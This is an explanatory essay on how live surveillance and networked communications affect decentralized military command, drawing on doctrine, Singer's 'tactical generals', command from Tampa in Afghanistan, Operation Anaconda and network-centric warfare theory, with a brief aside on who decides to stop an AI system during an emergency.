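# How live surveillance and networked communications affect decentralized command

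## Decentralized command and the spread of live information

Decentralized command lets people close to events make decisions without asking first. Most Western armed forces say they practice it, and many civilian organizations work in a similar way. It developed when distant superiors could not see what was happening and could give little direction in time. Both limits have eased, slowly since the telegraph and quickly since the late 1990s.

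US Army Sergeant First Class Jerae Perez imagines a platoon leader, usually a lieutenant with thirty or forty soldiers, clearing a compound building by building while a drone circles overhead. The scene comes from *Cognitive Fratricide* (2026), an essay published by the Modern War Institute, a research center at the West Point military academy. The drone's video goes to the company command post, one level up, and to the battalion operations center, one level above that. The lieutenant has the authority to choose which door to enter next. But the battalion commander, who set the task, now has a live feed, meaning video or tracking data that a headquarters sees as events happen, and can order the platoon through a different door by radio.

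### Command, control and intent

The US Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines command and control separately. Command is the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by rank or assignment. Control is the regulation of forces so that they accomplish the mission as the commander intends, and it includes collecting, processing and displaying information. A live feed is therefore an instrument of control, but people disagree about whether it also changes command, that is, who decides in practice. Every superior has a reason to watch the feed because, under the manual, a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility, so a battalion commander still answers for a lieutenant's bad decision.

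Mission command is the military doctrine of decentralized command. Superiors set the purpose and the limits, and subordinates choose how to act. The US Army qualifies its definition with "appropriate to the situation", and it expects tighter control when many units must move in step, as in a river crossing, than when they pursue a retreating enemy. The idea goes back to Prussian reforms after Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, developed it under the name *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics, and the German army wrote it into its regulations in 1888. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that NATO has since made it its overarching philosophy of command, but also cites research that found considerable differences in how Western armies apply it.

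The commander's intent holds such a system together. It is a short statement of the purpose and desired result of an operation, and it guides subordinates when plans fail. The US Army wants it no longer than a brief paragraph, and plain enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. The manual's model is a letter of April 1864 in which Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and push into the enemy's interior. Grant declined to supply a plan of campaign, preferring to "leave you free to execute it in your own way," but he asked to see Sherman's plan. A subordinate whose orders no longer fit the situation may depart from them, but only to serve the stated purpose.

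Economists call what Grant gave away a decision right, meaning recognized authority to make a particular kind of decision. Hepworth and colleagues describe a centralized force as one that gathers decision rights in one person or a few and a decentralized force as one that spreads them, with nearly all real forces mixing the two. Because each right covers a particular kind of decision, a battalion commander may let the lieutenant choose a route but keep the right to call in an air strike. A new technology could therefore move one of these rights upward and leave the other where it was.

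### Why armies let juniors decide

The oldest argument for decentralized command rests on local knowledge. The US Army holds that, in most instances, lower commanders have the clearest understanding of their own situations. In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling argue more generally that some knowledge is difficult to transfer, and that this difficulty encourages organizations to give decision rights to the people who have the knowledge. For example, a lieutenant may hear voices behind a wall and know which squad has not slept, and reporting all this upward would take longer than acting on it. Jensen and Meckling add that people with decision rights also have their own interests, so organizations that delegate need some system to motivate them to use those rights well.

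Even a perfectly informed headquarters needs time to assess a report and issue an order. The manual's premise is that no single person can keep up with all the decisions combat requires. Moltke thought the advantage a commander expects from continual personal intervention "largely illusory", because such a commander takes over work that belongs to others, ruins their effectiveness, and multiplies his own tasks until he cannot do them all.

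Subordinates may also be unable to reach their commanders for instructions. The US Army tells commanders to assume that communications will fail at times and to write orders that still work when they do. Its example is the Allied landing in Sicily in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever they found, cutting telephone lines and blocking roads, and some German reports put their strength at ten times the real figure. The example shows that isolated units can act effectively, but it is weak evidence of how often they do, since armies choose such examples to encourage imitation. The French army of 1940, by contrast, followed a doctrine of "methodical battle", which kept control with senior commanders and assumed excellent communications and an enemy as deliberate as itself. Both assumptions proved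 wrong in the ten days after 10 May.

One argument for decentralized command depends on slow communications. The US Army's field regulations of 1905 told officers to avoid detailed instructions when an order would take a considerable time to arrive, because the situation might change on the way. Taken literally, that argument no longer applies when orders arrive in a second. *To What Extent Has the Theory and Practice of Military Command Changed*, an essay in the *Australian Army Journal*, argues that mission command was necessary in the twentieth century because communications were too limited for the scale and pace of operations. Better communications should therefore, in theory, reduce the need for it. But the essay concludes that the need remains, because war has also become more complex and forces in Ukraine struggle to communicate over crowded radio frequencies.

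### From the telegraph to drone video

The historian Martin van Creveld, quoted in *Airborne Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (Floyd, 2013), saw command as a perpetual race between the information commanders demand and what their systems can deliver. For a long time, these systems delivered little. Napoleon had to go to Moscow with his army to direct it, Correll (2016) notes in an *Air Force Magazine* history of command technology. In January 1815, Andrew Jackson fought the British at New Orleans more than two weeks after diplomats in Belgium had signed the treaty ending the war.

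The telegraph let commanders send orders quickly to distant forces wherever there were lines. Singer (2009), a defense analyst, writes in *Tactical Generals* that generals in England discovered during the Crimean War of 1853–56 that they could send daily plans to the front in Russia, and began doing so. He gives no separate source for the story, but it fits what the equipment could do. Because the telegraph carried only words, a general in London could issue an order within the day while knowing nothing of the ground beyond what he had read in the last message.

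Radio could reach units that wire could not, and leaders in the Second World War used it in different ways. Singer writes that Adolf Hitler was notorious for bypassing the army's command staff to issue highly detailed orders to individual units on the Eastern Front. American headquarters mostly assigned broad objectives and waited for reports after the action. Limited communications partly explain the difference. Correll describes an American network so slow and overloaded early in the war that messages to field commanders and their answers took hours or sometimes days. General George Marshall's final warning to Hawaii on 7 December 1941 went by commercial telegram and reached Honolulu 22 minutes before the Japanese attack, but the local commander's adjutant did not receive the decoded message until 2:58 that afternoon. By 1945 the network carried about 50 million words a day. Communications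 do not explain the whole difference, however. The German army had written mission tactics into its regulations, but this tradition of delegation did little to stop Hitler from using radio to bypass its commanders.

The United States launched the first communications satellite in December 1958. During the Vietnam War the American commander-in-chief directed operations from Hawaii over submarine cables and satellites, and in 1982 the commander of the British task force in the Falklands worked from England by satellite telephone. According to the same *Australian Army Journal* essay, the brigade commander on the islands gave his orders face to face before each battle because his radios were insecure. He told his battalion commanders what he wanted and left the method to them. The British had a better link across the Atlantic than between the brigade commander and his battalions, which is one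 reason that better communications alone don't predict who will make the decisions.

In 1996 the US military adopted the Global Command and Control System, which plots the positions of friendly forces on a digital map as they move. During the 1999 Kosovo air campaign, the Predator, an unmanned aircraft, sent live video to the air operations center. In 2001 staff in Tampa, Florida, watched such video from the war in Afghanistan and made decisions about targets. Superiors no longer depended on reports. They could see the drone operator's footage live and take over the decision to shoot. In the Modern War Institute's *The Clarity Fallacy* (2026), Perez contrasts live video with messages sent by horseback, telegraph, radio and email, which arrived in fragments and often too late to shape the decisions they described. A live feed reaches several headquarters at once, while the decision is still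 open.

### Three changes under one name

"Connectivity" covers at least three separate developments: superiors see more, superiors can give orders faster, and subordinates also know more. The same equipment often brings all three, but historically each has also occurred more or less alone.

President Lyndon Johnson could give orders quickly, and he chose individual bombing targets in Vietnam although, as Correll notes, officials in Washington had no full picture of the war. In the practice that the US Air Force calls "reachback," forward headquarters sent their data to analysts in the United States, who could return targeting information within 30 minutes, but decisions were supposed to stay in the theater of war. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, warned that without discipline reachback would become "reachforward," with the people at home directing the fight.

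Networked communications also keep subordinates better informed, which is the effect people most easily forget. On 17 January 1991, in the Saudi desert, Lieutenant General Frederick Franks received a radio report that 55 Iraqi tanks had crossed the Kuwaiti border and were fighting Egyptian troops. Within seconds, his helicopter commander radioed that two battalions of attack helicopters were on alert. The commander of the nearest cavalry regiment called to say that he had already ordered a unit forward. Both had been listening on the command radio net and had acted before Franks told them to. Franks could hear everything and could have overruled them, but the shared net had allowed his subordinates to make the first decisions. The US Army tells this story in its manual and credits training and trust as well as the radio.

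Live video and instant messages weaken some of the reasons for letting junior leaders make decisions. Video reduces their advantage in local knowledge, though only for what a camera can show, and messages cut the time lost in asking a superior. Shared information strengthens the case for letting junior leaders decide, because a platoon leader who knows where the neighboring platoon is has less need of a superior to coordinate them. None of the three gives the commander more time in the day or helps when the network goes down.

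### Taking a decision and handing it up

One way a decision can move to a higher level of command is for a superior to step in and make it, as when a general watching drone video radios a captain with instructions on where to place his soldiers. Perez attributes this impulse to an expectation, which comes with live video, that a headquarters should be able to correct whatever it can see. The intervention is micromanagement if the superior is making detailed decisions that were assigned to a competent subordinate, but not if the superior had kept the authority to make them all along.

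Subordinates can also give up decisions through upward referral, in which they ask for approval of decisions they already have the authority to make. In the second Modern War Institute essay, a squad leader knows his task and route and has the authority to move, but he radios for confirmation and waits for approval, which delays the plan without changing it. No one has to interfere for this to happen. Staying off the radio can keep a battalion commander from taking over his lieutenants' decisions, but it is not enough to stop them from referring decisions to him.

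It is hard to tell from outside whether a superior took over a small decision or a subordinate passed it up, since both end with headquarters approving it. Detailed orders make the distinction even less clear. The US Army warns that overly detailed orders force subordinates to refer large numbers of decisions upward. The junior leader asks for approval, but only because the superior's written orders had already removed the right to decide. The Army's manual also tells subordinates to report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander specifically refuses. This leaves the decision with the subordinate, provided that nobody waits for a reply. Under the manual, a leader who intends to depart from orders should try to reach the commander first if time permits. Sherman, hundreds of miles from Grant, often would not have had time. On a working network the commander is nearly always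 within reach, so the same instruction requires far more conversations.

Writers disagree about what happens to decision rights when superiors can watch events live and intervene at once, and about whether the result is harmful. Singer argues that the technology draws senior leaders into small decisions, which takes them away from their own work and deprives their juniors of experience. Advocates of network-centric warfare, the theory that linking sensors, commanders and weapons in one network makes a force more effective, expected shared information to free junior leaders to act. Defenders of close oversight reply that a superior is often right to step in, because he or she must answer for the outcome and may know things the junior does not. The same dispute now extends to organizations that monitor AI systems through dashboards, which are screens that gather status data and alerts for people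 supervising many activities at once. In an AI emergency, a fast-moving event in which an AI system is causing or may soon cause serious harm, somebody must decide whether to stop or restrict the system. With a dashboard, that decision could go to a leader who already has more decisions than he or she can make in time.

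## The case that live information draws senior leaders into small decisions

Singer calls a senior officer who uses live information to make his juniors' decisions a "tactical general". He meant the phrase as the reverse of the "strategic corporal", Marine general Charles Krulak's name for a junior soldier who can call in enough firepower to affect the outcome of a campaign. Singer's main example is an American four-star general he interviewed in December 2007. The general had spent two hours at his headquarters watching video from a Predator drone. He saw two insurgent leaders slip into a compound of houses, and then other men coming and going, openly armed. Once he was certain that the compound was a legitimate target, he ordered the strike and chose the size of bomb the pilots should drop. He told Singer this unprompted and with pride, to show how he took personal charge of operations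 for which he was responsible.

### From accountability to the choice of bomb

The argument starts from responsibility. The general expected to answer for the strike if it killed the wrong people, so he thought he should make sure of it himself if the equipment allowed. Singer accepts that this makes sense, because nobody knows the commander's intent better than the commander, and armies have lost battles because subordinates misread it. Snodgrass's *From Fog to Friction* (2012), a student paper from the US Naval War College, finds the same motive in General Wesley Clark, who commanded NATO's forces during the 1999 Kosovo air campaign. Clark went around two subordinate commanders and matched weapons to targets himself. He explained afterwards that he would have to answer for the operation's success or failure.

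Clark seems to have done this without watching anything live. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reach-Forward* (2002) reports that the Predator video of 1999 did not go to him or leave the theater of war. But an officer told Snodgrass he recalled the feeds distracting people in the Pentagon, which shut them off everywhere except the watch floor. If the magazine is right, a commander who feels responsible and has a good telephone line can get involved in small decisions without video, as President Johnson did during the Vietnam War.

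Singer next argues that generals can now watch a battle and intervene in it at the same time. When the invasion of Iraq began in 2003, one drone system supported all of the Army's V Corps. A few years later, about 700 drones did. Singer also suggests a motive that has little to do with duty, which is that generals don't want to miss a battle just because they have been promoted. They have spent their careers preparing for battle and tend to remember their time in the field as the best part.

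Senior leaders with live information have intervened in small decisions. One battalion commander in Iraq had four generals, with twelve stars between them, telling him where to put his units during a battle. A special operations captain was hunting an insurgent who had escaped from a raid when a brigadier general four layers above him, watching Predator video in Baghdad, radioed orders on where to place individual soldiers. Another officer said that people hundreds of miles away told him which roads to take on raids in Afghanistan. A network also connects a unit to headquarters other than its own, and their orders may conflict. A Marine officer in Afghanistan seized a town 50 miles away after receiving three different orders from three senior commanders: to seize the town, to seize only the road outside it, and to do nothing beyond patrolling within five miles of the base.

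Singer asks who was doing the general's job while the general was watching the compound. The captains and colonels he had displaced could not take up the questions of strategy and policy that he had put aside. The reasoning is sound, since a general's time is limited, but Singer names no strategic decision that went unmade because a general was watching video. Armed Forces Journal's *Air heads* (2006), William Arkin's review of three studies of the Afghan war, comes closer to giving an example. Arkin describes leaders in Tampa and Washington controlling air strikes in detail while Washington failed to form a strategy for Afghanistan after the Taliban. However, he blames that failure mainly on ignorance of the country, which more free time might not have fixed.

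A former Predator squadron commander told Singer that a general sitting behind four big screens might intervene and save the day the first time. But he worried that a lieutenant would learn to think the people in the rear are smarter, and would one day have to make the decisions as a colonel or general without having practiced. The Marine with three sets of orders had the confidence to choose among them because he had fought in the Gulf War of 1991. The commander's worry was still a forecast in 2009, because the lieutenants had not yet become colonels. Singer also had no comparison between officers whose superiors interfered and officers whose superiors left them alone.

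Intervention also takes time. Four of Singer's interviewees used the phrase "Mother, may I?" for what happens when generals want to inspect a situation themselves before anyone acts. An Air Force officer in the Middle East told him that information that could have saved lives once sat in someone's email queue for six hours. This story supports the argument less well than the others, because Singer does not say whose queue it was or what decision the officer was waiting for. The delay may have come from someone being slow to read email rather than from a general watching too closely.

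### Command from Tampa, 2001–02

Historians know much more about the first months of the war in Afghanistan. Benjamin Lambeth covers them in *Air Power Against Terror* (2005), a study by the American research organization RAND for US Central Command's air forces. General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, ran the war from Tampa, Florida, while his air commander worked eight time zones away at an operations center in Saudi Arabia. In the Gulf War, General Norman Schwarzkopf had moved to Riyadh, a short drive from his air commander. He did not follow air strikes in real time, according to *Air & Space Forces Magazine*.

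On the first night of bombing, 7 October 2001, an armed CIA Predator followed a column of vehicles from a Taliban compound near Kandahar into the city. The column stopped at a building that one analyst took for a mosque and another for a private house. Some viewers thought they saw Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, get out of the first vehicle. The operations center in Saudi Arabia asked to strike at once, and Franks was reportedly inclined to agree because of the video. His legal officer warned that the column might be a ruse to provoke civilian deaths. The rules also required approval from Washington. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld gave it immediately and telephoned the president, but by then the man had gone. In the first six weeks, the operations center reportedly had senior Taliban or al-Qaeda leaders targeted as many as ten times but did not get clearance to strike before they moved.

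These delays do not show that live video causes micromanagement. Leaders in Washington and Tampa had reserved such decisions for themselves before the bombing started, so they were not overriding a subordinate who had the authority to decide. On the first night, the video inclined Franks to act, and the legal advice and the call to Washington caused the delay. The president also wanted tight control because he feared that civilian deaths would make the campaign look like a war on Islam. RAND calls the leaders' involvement "defensible up to a point". Communications did make this control possible, since without a link from the drone to Florida and the Pentagon, leaders would have had to delegate these decisions or give up most such strikes.

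In another case, a Predator located a house that a Taliban commander used as his headquarters. The house had once belonged to General Dostum, an Afghan warlord allied with the Americans, and an aircraft could have destroyed it within minutes. Central Command's intelligence director wanted a second source and sent photographs for Dostum to confirm. They took three days to reach him, and by then the Taliban had left. Central Command had some reason to be careful, because Dostum had tried to have American aircraft bomb his rivals. Correll also reports the opposite error, in which the same intelligence staff's demands for total certainty about results led aircraft to attack targets they had already destroyed.

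People in the Saudi operations center worked 14 to 16 hours a day, largely because they had to deal with so many staff officers in Tampa and Washington. RAND concludes that senior leaders often intervened in tactical matters without any political or operational need, "simply because they could". In his memoir, which Snodgrass cites, Franks recalls spending hours in Tampa watching insurgents in a sport-utility vehicle and personally arranging for two F/A-18 jets to bomb them. He also conceded to reporters that his command may have watched one convoy for three and a half hours before aircraft struck it. Yet Armed Forces Journal quotes him as saying that the shared picture let his headquarters give guidance "without doing the tactical work of subordinate commanders".

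Most of this evidence comes from airmen. The Air Force paid for Lambeth's study, and Air Force officers resented an Army general's control of their targets. Arkin accepts the studies' picture of micromanagement but warns that they give a limited view of the war. The studies also describe a small campaign. The Taliban had weak air defenses, and American aircraft could circle while they waited for a decision from Florida. Lambeth thinks a war with a thousand or more combat flights a day could not work that way.

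### Operation Anaconda

In March 2002 American and Afghan troops attacked al-Qaeda fighters in the Shah-i-Kot valley in eastern Afghanistan. Major General Franklin Hagenbeck, who commanded the American ground forces, followed the battle from Bagram air base on Predator drone video. Officers in the Persian Gulf, Tampa and the Pentagon watched the same video and called his staff during the fighting with questions and suggestions. Some wanted details only because they thought their own generals would ask for them at the morning briefing. Hagenbeck called this "disruptive", and Singer quotes him as evidence that the feed made distant officers feel entitled to join the battle.

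RAND gives a fuller and milder version of what Hagenbeck said. The calls were disruptive "at first", but the higher staffs "started backing off" after his staff began posting detailed battle reports several times a day on the military's classified network. Since they backed off once they had written reports, they probably wanted information more than control. The interruptions still took up a headquarters' time in the middle of a battle, but Hagenbeck found a simple remedy that did not require anyone to turn off the video. Both accounts rest on the same March 2002 *Washington Post* article, which Snodgrass also cites, so they do not corroborate one another.

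The operation's planners expected 150 to 200 enemy fighters, but troops met 600 or 700, and eight Americans died in the first three days. Lambeth blames the bad start on poor intelligence, communication failures, and ground commanders who had arranged too little air support. He does not attribute any of the deaths to orders from someone watching from afar.

The worst fighting came on 4 March on a mountaintop that the troops later named Roberts Ridge. A Predator filmed part of it, though the special operations troops below did not know it was there. Army Rangers then flew in to help a team of Navy SEALs. Although the network could carry video of the mountain, poor communications kept the Rangers' helicopter crews from learning that the SEALs had already left the ridgeline. Al-Qaeda fighters were waiting at the landing site.

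Hagenbeck wanted more say over the drones. The air operations center sometimes moved a Predator away from an area he wished to see, and he had to go through channels to get it back. He argued that the drone's operator should sit next to the ground commander. His experience supports only part of Singer's case, because he was uncomfortable with how much the officers in Tampa and the Pentagon could see, but he also thought the commander in the fight needed more control over what the camera showed.

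### Why distant viewers misread what they see

A Predator's camera covers a very small part of a battle, and officers compare it to looking through a soda straw. Major Louis Bello, who coordinated fire support for the 10th Mountain Division during Anaconda, said the video tends to "seduce" commanders into treating what they can see as the whole story, when events elsewhere are often more important. Staff in the Saudi operations center called the feed "Predator crack". One of them told Lambeth that senior officers interpreted the pictures themselves and asked the drone's analysts to search for a cave entrance because they had lost sight of a man on a goat. Each such request points the camera away from something else.

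Cameras with a wider view have eased this difficulty. Correll writes that by 2016 the Gorgon Stare system on the larger Reaper drone could view 64 square miles at once. But a wide view also causes problems, as Franks found with a map that covered all of Iraq.

During the 2003 invasion, Franks's headquarters used Blue Force Tracker, which shows each American unit's position as a blue icon. Early in the war, Franks saw no Iraqi units near several units of V Corps and concluded that they were sitting idle. According to Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor's history *Cobra II*, on which Singer relies, he tracked down his land commander and berated him. The units were in fact in one of the hardest fights of the invasion. They were fighting Saddam Fedayeen, irregulars whose groups were too small to have their own icons on a map of that scale. The display correctly showed where Franks's own troops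 were, which may be why he also trusted it to show whether they were fighting, which it could not do.

Franks told a more positive story about the same kind of display at a 2004 conference on network-centric warfare. Route Fifty's *Franks credits technology with decisive wins* (2004) reports that he watched a group of blue icons moving toward Baghdad, far ahead of its squadron, and feared that it had outrun its support. Then he got word that a reconnaissance force was only 30 minutes behind and that American troops would take the city's airport in less than four hours. He meant the story as praise for the technology, but in both stories he misjudged the situation from the map alone. In the second, someone who knew more corrected him before he reprimanded anyone.

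Viewers may also see what their plan has led them to expect. During Operation Anaconda, American commanders watched live video of al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and took them for Americans, because the original plan had put Americans there. Singer takes this episode from the political scientist Stephen Biddle. The camera was pointing at the right place and the picture was current, so a wider view or a faster link would not have helped.

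Much of the information that matters to a decision never appears on a screen. In the Kosovo campaign, Brigadier General Randall Gelwix, who directed shifts at the air operations center, learned that he could not just delay a group of aircraft by an hour and a half to wait for better weather. The tanker planes that refueled them came from England, took four and a half hours to arrive, and were already scheduled for the next day. Officers in the theater found it hard enough to keep track of weather, runways, tankers and the wishes of host governments. Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that it was harder still for people in Tampa, who had the pictures but not this other information.

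A distant general could ask the people on the spot about such things. Snodgrass thinks that many do not ask, or do not listen, because decision makers give extra weight to what they know themselves, even when someone further down has better information. Video probably strengthens this habit, because a general watching a screen may feel that he has seen the place for himself, whereas he knows he is relying on the captain when he reads a captain's report.

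### Nanomanagement and the crowd at the screen

Most of Singer's witnesses received orders, but Major Tommy Sowers, a Special Forces officer who taught at West Point, watched a general give them. In an essay for the academy's Combating Terrorism Center, Sowers describes being in the command center in Baghdad in the summer of 2006 when the general, with dozens of staff around him, used drone video to direct aircraft and troops toward a target 20 miles away. The general gave orders as specific as "Follow that second truck" and kept asking his legal officer whether he saw hostile intent. Sowers had seen a similar scene in a 1998 promotional film, in which a stout colonel fought a distant battle from an armchair, and had found it comical at the time.

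Sowers calls this "nanomanagement". In his usage, a micromanager closely controls his immediate subordinates, while a nanomanager can closely monitor and control everyone in the organization, down to the lowest level. The distinction matters for decentralized command because the general in Baghdad bypassed every intermediate officer, including the colonel who reported to him, and took a decision away from each of them.

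Sowers, like Singer, argues that superiors interfere because they must answer for results and because generals would rather join a fight than review budgets. He takes a third explanation from the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who argued that organizations delegate authority when they can see clearly what their people do and achieve, and centralize it when they cannot. A counterinsurgency has few front lines to track and no easy measure of whether a neighborhood is being won over, so leaders who are unsure how the war is going may keep control of whatever they can see. If Wilson is right, generals would interfere more in a long war against insurgents than in a fast conventional invasion.

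Sowers worries most about the loss of trust. An army spends heavily on choosing and training professionals so that it can let them use their judgment, and constant monitoring wastes part of that investment. Monitoring also favors facts that are easy to report, such as the number of patrols, over those that are hard to quantify, such as a sheikh's tone of voice. However, Sowers does not say how the raid ended or what the officers whom the general bypassed would have done differently.

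Brigadier General David Coffman of the Marine Corps made a similar complaint in a speech while he was working in the Pentagon's command center. AFCEA's *Marine Corps General Decries Predator Imagery Allure* reports that he compared the appeal of Predator video to pornography. On a ship, he had watched a mission with a fellow commander while staff threw people out of the room because 50 others wanted to watch. In counterterrorism operations, he said, about ten command centers might be watching the same objective at once. He thought this drew leaders into making centralized, last-minute decisions. When someone on the defense secretary's staff asked how late he could "get in on this game", Coffman begged the secretary to stop and let the people on the mission fight it.

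One detail in Coffman's speech counts against a simple reading of his complaint. When he asked the commander beside him what he would decide on the basis of the pictures, the commander said he would decide nothing. He had delegated all his authority to lower-ranking officers and had only to tick off a list and call the president when the mission was over. He watched the whole mission and left the decisions to those officers. A crowd around a screen wastes a lot of senior officers' time, but it does not prove that any of them took a decision away from a subordinate.

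### How often it happens

Nobody in this debate offers a count of how often senior leaders intervene in small decisions. By the late 2000s, Army and Air Force drones were flying almost 600,000 hours a year, and Singer describes fewer than ten interventions from the wars of that decade. Those figures can't be used to calculate a rate, because most drone flights never interest a general. That would require a record of the operations senior officers watched, showing how often they intervened and how the operations turned out with and without intervention.

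Without such a record, the stories that reach print are likely to be the bad ones. A captain who gets a foolish order from Baghdad remembers it and tells a researcher. He has less reason to do so when a general spots an ambush on the video, and nothing to tell when the general watches in silence. Many of Singer's interviewees are anonymous, so other researchers cannot ask the generals for their side. Singer does not report that the two-hour strike went wrong, and a long look at the compound may have improved it. Repetition has also made the evidence seem more extensive than it is. Snodgrass, for instance, retells the stories of the battalion commander and the special operations captain from Singer's essay.

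*Command in Air War* (Kometer, 2007) compares centralized and decentralized control of air power. Arkin reports Kometer's finding that Washington's early decision to withhold authority in Afghanistan "created a precedent" that outlasted the restrictions. Central Command continued to treat the air commander as someone it could not fully trust. This suggests that an organization can keep decisions at the top out of habit, regardless of what its leaders see on a screen.

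The best evidence against Singer comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Basrah, Baghdad and Beyond*, an official U.S. Marine Corps history, grants that senior headquarters had probably never received so much information and that this looked like a recipe for micromanagement. "But generally that did not happen," it concludes. On 7 April, armored troops of the 3rd Infantry Division drove into central Baghdad on what their commanders had planned as a raid, then decided they could stay. Their corps commander told Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who led all the coalition's land forces. McKiernan, whom Franks had berated over the map, endorsed the idea and made it plain that the choice belonged to the corps commander.

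The Marine history gives three reasons for this restraint. Most senior officers chose to hold back most of the time. Events moved faster than good information about them, and McKiernan thought it better not to act on first reports because they were so often wrong. Finally, poor links to moving units and to units in cities often kept headquarters from interfering when they wanted to. Only the first reason depends on the generals' discipline. The other two depended on the pace of a three-week advance and on the radios of 2003, and better equipment would weaken both.

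## The case that shared information lets junior leaders decide

Advocates of network-centric warfare expected the same equipment to move decisions down to junior leaders. They argued that if every unit can see the same picture of the battlefield, neighboring units can adjust to one another without an order. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a technical adviser at the Pentagon, brought the idea to a wide military audience in *Network Centric Warfare* (1998), an article for the naval magazine *Proceedings*. They called this bottom-up coordination "self-synchronization".

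A year later Garstka, David Alberts and Frederick Stein published a fuller definition, which Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Network-centric warfare 21st century* reproduces. They expected shared awareness, faster command, more lethal forces and "a degree of self-synchronization". AFCEA reports that in 2001 the Defense Department told Congress that a well-networked force shares more information, which gives its units the same awareness of the situation. The department argued that this awareness lets units collaborate and synchronize themselves, which makes the force much more effective.

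The Pentagon could buy equipment to give units shared awareness, and it did. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* says the idea dominated American military thinking and influenced purchases such as the Navy's Littoral Combat Ship. Moving from shared awareness to self-synchronization depends instead on people acting on what they know without waiting for permission. A lieutenant may see on a map that the next platoon needs help but have no authority to move.

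### Coordination without orders

In *Power to the Edge* (2003), Alberts and Hayes extended the argument from networks to whole organizations. The "edge" is where an organization meets the enemy or the customer, and in a hierarchy the people there usually have the lowest rank and the least power. In what Alberts and Hayes call an edge organization, nearly everyone can get the information they need and deal directly with their peers. Middle layers that pass reports up and orders down have less to do, so they shrink.

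In older systems, the sender of a report had to work out who needed it and how to reach them. On a network, a unit can post what it knows and let others search for it, so a platoon does not depend on a staff officer realizing that a report matters to it. Alberts and Hayes give the small example of a Navy support center that used Microsoft NetMeeting, a commercial program, to answer several SEAL teams' questions in real time during operations in Afghanistan and Iraq.

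Senior leaders still choose the goals, allocate resources and set limits. But they are supposed to get the behavior they want by arranging these conditions beforehand, rather than by watching for departures from a plan and correcting them. Alberts and Hayes regard micromanagement as a failure to do the commander's own job. In response to the worry that nobody will be accountable, they argue that a shared record of the intent, the resources and the situation makes it easier to judge whether each person acted well. Such a record would help a superior assess a captain after a bad strike, but it would not remove the motive of Singer's four-star general, who expected to answer for the strike himself.

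*Power to the Edge* lists four conditions for self-synchronization: a clear and consistent understanding of the intent, good information that everyone shares, competence at every level, and trust in people and equipment. Alberts and Hayes do not recommend self-synchronization unless a force meets all four. Only the second depends mainly on technology, and even a perfect network cannot make a badly trained company competent.

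Their main historical example, the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, involved no network. Before the battle, Admiral Nelson met his captains repeatedly to discuss an unusual plan to sail straight at the enemy's line and break it up, instead of forming a parallel line and exchanging fire. Once the fighting began, the captains could hardly communicate, but they still came to one another's aid, often attacking a larger ship from both sides. The French and Spanish lost some 20 ships, while the British lost none. Over many weeks of conversation, the captains had developed a shared understanding of the plan and of one another's skill. The battle is good evidence that competent subordinates can coordinate without orders, but it provides little evidence that live information helps them do so.

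More recent advocates have reason to take Trafalgar seriously. *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* (Galey, 2026), a paper by a US Air Force major, starts from the premise that adversaries organize specifically to disrupt American information and communications. Against such an enemy, units that can coordinate only while they see the same screen will lose that ability just when they need it.

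### Who decides, who talks and who knows

Alberts and Hayes's *Understanding Command and Control* (2006) describes any system of command by three dimensions, which they developed with a NATO research group: the allocation of decision rights (who may decide what), the pattern of interaction (who communicates with whom and how well) and the distribution of information (who knows what). They draw the dimensions as the sides of a cube. A traditional hierarchy sits in one corner, with decisions concentrated at the top, communication confined to the chain of command and information tightly held. An edge organization sits in the opposite corner.

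The cube helps distinguish changes that the word "connectivity" lumps together. Suppose a battalion headquarters starts receiving a drone's video of a lieutenant's platoon. The distribution of information has changed, but the lieutenant still has the right to choose which door the platoon enters next. If the battalion commander then gets a radio link to each squad, the pattern of interaction changes too, but the lieutenant's authority can stay the same. The decision right moves in practice only when the commander starts choosing doors or the lieutenant starts waiting for him to do so. A headquarters could also let its lieutenants choose their own routes without giving them any new equipment.

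Armies used to have less choice about who shared information with whom, because information traveled along the chain of command. *Understanding Command and Control* argues that networks have broken this link, so an organization now has to decide who shares information with whom separately from who commands whom. The paper also considers where decisions are actually made, which may differ from what the organization chart shows. In an ambush, for example, a junior commander reacts first and informs headquarters afterwards, making a decision that the plan had assigned to someone else.

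Alberts and Hayes admit that the three dimensions are "not really independent" and that the cube therefore distorts them somewhat. They treat decision rights as the most fundamental, because whoever holds authority can decide who may talk to whom, which largely determines who learns what. If they are right, a general who wants to keep decisions can also shape the network to suit himself. In a footnote, they add that network-centric warfare does not directly address the allocation of decision rights, whereas an edge organization requires their wide distribution. An armed force could therefore build everything in the Pentagon's 2001 plan without changing who makes decisions.

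*Power to the Edge* lists six ways of commanding that worked in the twentieth century, from fixed orders issued on a regular cycle to near-complete autonomy for subordinates. Alberts and Hayes write that any of the six is possible on a good network, and that commanders will have the means to "centralize C2 almost completely" (C2 is command and control). Such autonomy has been very rare since the telegraph let senior commanders stay in touch. The Israeli army thought the most successful system in history was the German one of the Second World War, which gave field commanders great freedom. It still chose a system that let headquarters intervene, because it feared losing control of key engagements.

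In *Tyranny of the Immediate*, a Canadian Forces College paper, McMullen (2020) disagrees with the advocates, arguing that digital command systems weaken the reasons for decentralizing because they let headquarters gather information and direct distant units during a battle. He concedes that the designers meant information to travel up, down and across. But he quotes the military writer Douglas Macgregor, who says command centers in the 1991 Gulf War "acted as information depots" and passed little information on. If Macgregor is right, the network changed what generals knew without helping junior leaders coordinate.

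When both ends of the chain of command are well connected, headquarters can bypass junior leaders. C4ISRNET's *Will new Army network tech lead to more — or less — micromanagement?* describes a 2017 rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center, where the Army was introducing new network equipment. A platoon leader complained that higher headquarters messaged his soldiers directly to ask why they were not moving. His brigade commander, several levels up, could see each unit only as a dot on a map. This kind of network was supposed to make such messages unnecessary, though one platoon leader's complaint cannot show how common they were.

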